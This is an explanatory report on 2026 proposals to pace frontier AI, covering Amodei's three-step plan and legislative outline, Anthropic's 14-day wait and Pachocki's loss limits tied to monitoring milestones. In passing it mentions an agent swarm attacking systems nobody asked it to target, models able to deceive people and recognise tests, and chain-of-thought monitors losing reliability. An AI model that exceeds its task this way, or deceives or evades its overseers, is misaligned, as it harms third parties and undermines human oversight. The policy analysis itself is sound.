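At the average error rates, an automatic response is worth making only if its benefit in a real acceleration is more than 3.8 times the harm it does in a false alarm. Many security measures easily meet this standard, since Anthropic's 18,000 flaws needed fixing however fast its models were improving. A long halt is harder to justify on the first alarm, but much easier once other evidence, such as records of compute and of AI's part in the research, also indicates acceleration.

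This reasoning holds only if the company can still respond effectively after missing an acceleration. If a miss could lead to an irreversible loss of control, the benefit of acting early might be far more than 3.8 times the downside, and even a weak alarm could justify a delay.

### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for capabilities to advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Its first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Its second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

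He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. Current models can do both, and he argues that an extra year or two to study them before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as government supervisors work on the premises of some banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

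Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists two further limits: safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

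The waiting period would apply to each powerful new model whether or not progress was speeding up, so a slow test can't delay it and there are no false alarms. But companies would also have to wait when nothing is wrong.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before its researchers may use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. During the wait, they may still use it for alignment, security and safety work. The proposed law would require a wait four to six times as long.

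The length of the wait matters because new models now arrive quickly. According to dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models in METR's report roughly five or six weeks apart. At that pace, researchers who wait 14 days can use the newest model for more than half the time before the next one is ready. If they waited 60 to 90 days, they would usually be using a model about two versions old. The longer wait would slow a feedback loop in which each model helped much more than the last, but it would do little to slow progress from larger training runs or human ideas.

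Anthropic's own measures are also small compared with the time Amodei hopes to gain. Eight or nine six-week delays would add up to one extra year.

### Pachocki's shared limits

Pachocki's proposal, published by OpenAI in November, would limit how capable models can become before safety research catches up. Developers would agree on limits for pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not pass them until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set the next limits and milestone.

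His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written-out reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get less reliable as loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, and models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them. He also wants companies to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses them.

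Pachocki did not propose a number for the first limit. If the limit were 0.70, OpenAI would reach it around the end of January 2027 at the 2026 rate of improvement. OpenAI would then have to stop lowering the loss of its base models unless the new monitoring method was ready.

With a limit on loss, developers don't have to choose a baseline or estimate a slope. They can also measure loss during pretraining, before the finished model has helped anyone with research. However, nobody knows which loss corresponds to a dangerous ability, so the limit could be too strict or too loose. Loss also doesn't measure gains from post-training, so a company could stay at a loss of 0.70 and keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning. The "other measurements" would have to detect those gains.

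Pachocki leaves open who would check the measurements and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. In Amodei's outline, evaluators would work inside the companies and regulators could block a model. The two proposals could work together, with embedded evaluators checking the loss and the milestone.

### Could companies get around the limits?

A limit on loss would give companies a reason to make their models look worse. For example, leaving some kinds of code out of the training data could raise a model's loss on OpenAI's test text without making the model much less capable at other work. A shared, secret test text and access to the training data would make this kind of manipulation easier to detect.

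Companies could also refuse to publish. In *thezvi*'s reading, securities law gave Anthropic a reason to hold back its loss figures until its quiet period after the stock-market launch ended on 14 December. Anthropic still published its loss curve before then, after Microsoft had reported a figure, so openness by one company seems to put some pressure on others.

Risk reports are easier to manipulate than a single number. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a law could specify a report that companies would find hard to game. He also thinks the evaluators embedded in companies have less access than promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic under this arrangement since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

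Without such access, outsiders can't tell whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research under the 14-day rule. A better tool for finding errors in training code, for instance, could help with both safety and capability research.

### Would rivals join?

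A company that slows down alone may simply lose its lead. Other leading laboratories supported Amodei's call, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, The Indian Express reports. Support for the call also doesn't always mean support for slower research. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect the public from misuse but would not stop the feedback loop, because a company's researchers use its models before their release.

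Amodei argues that a leading company can draw others towards safer practices by competing for staff and customers. There is some evidence for this, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also adopt embedded evaluators. But Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself when the company calling for restraint is ahead. A law would also bind unwilling American companies. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress makes such a law more likely, though Trump could veto it.

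China is a harder problem, since an American law would not bind its developers. Mathur says American models are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. One 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of that lead if it delayed American progress by the full 90 days. The real loss would be smaller, because research with older models would continue. Amodei would also restrict exports of advanced chips to preserve the lead, and he rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

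Some critics consider pacing far too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would not depend on detecting acceleration in time, but regulators would still need a way to recognise a forbidden model before a company finished building it.
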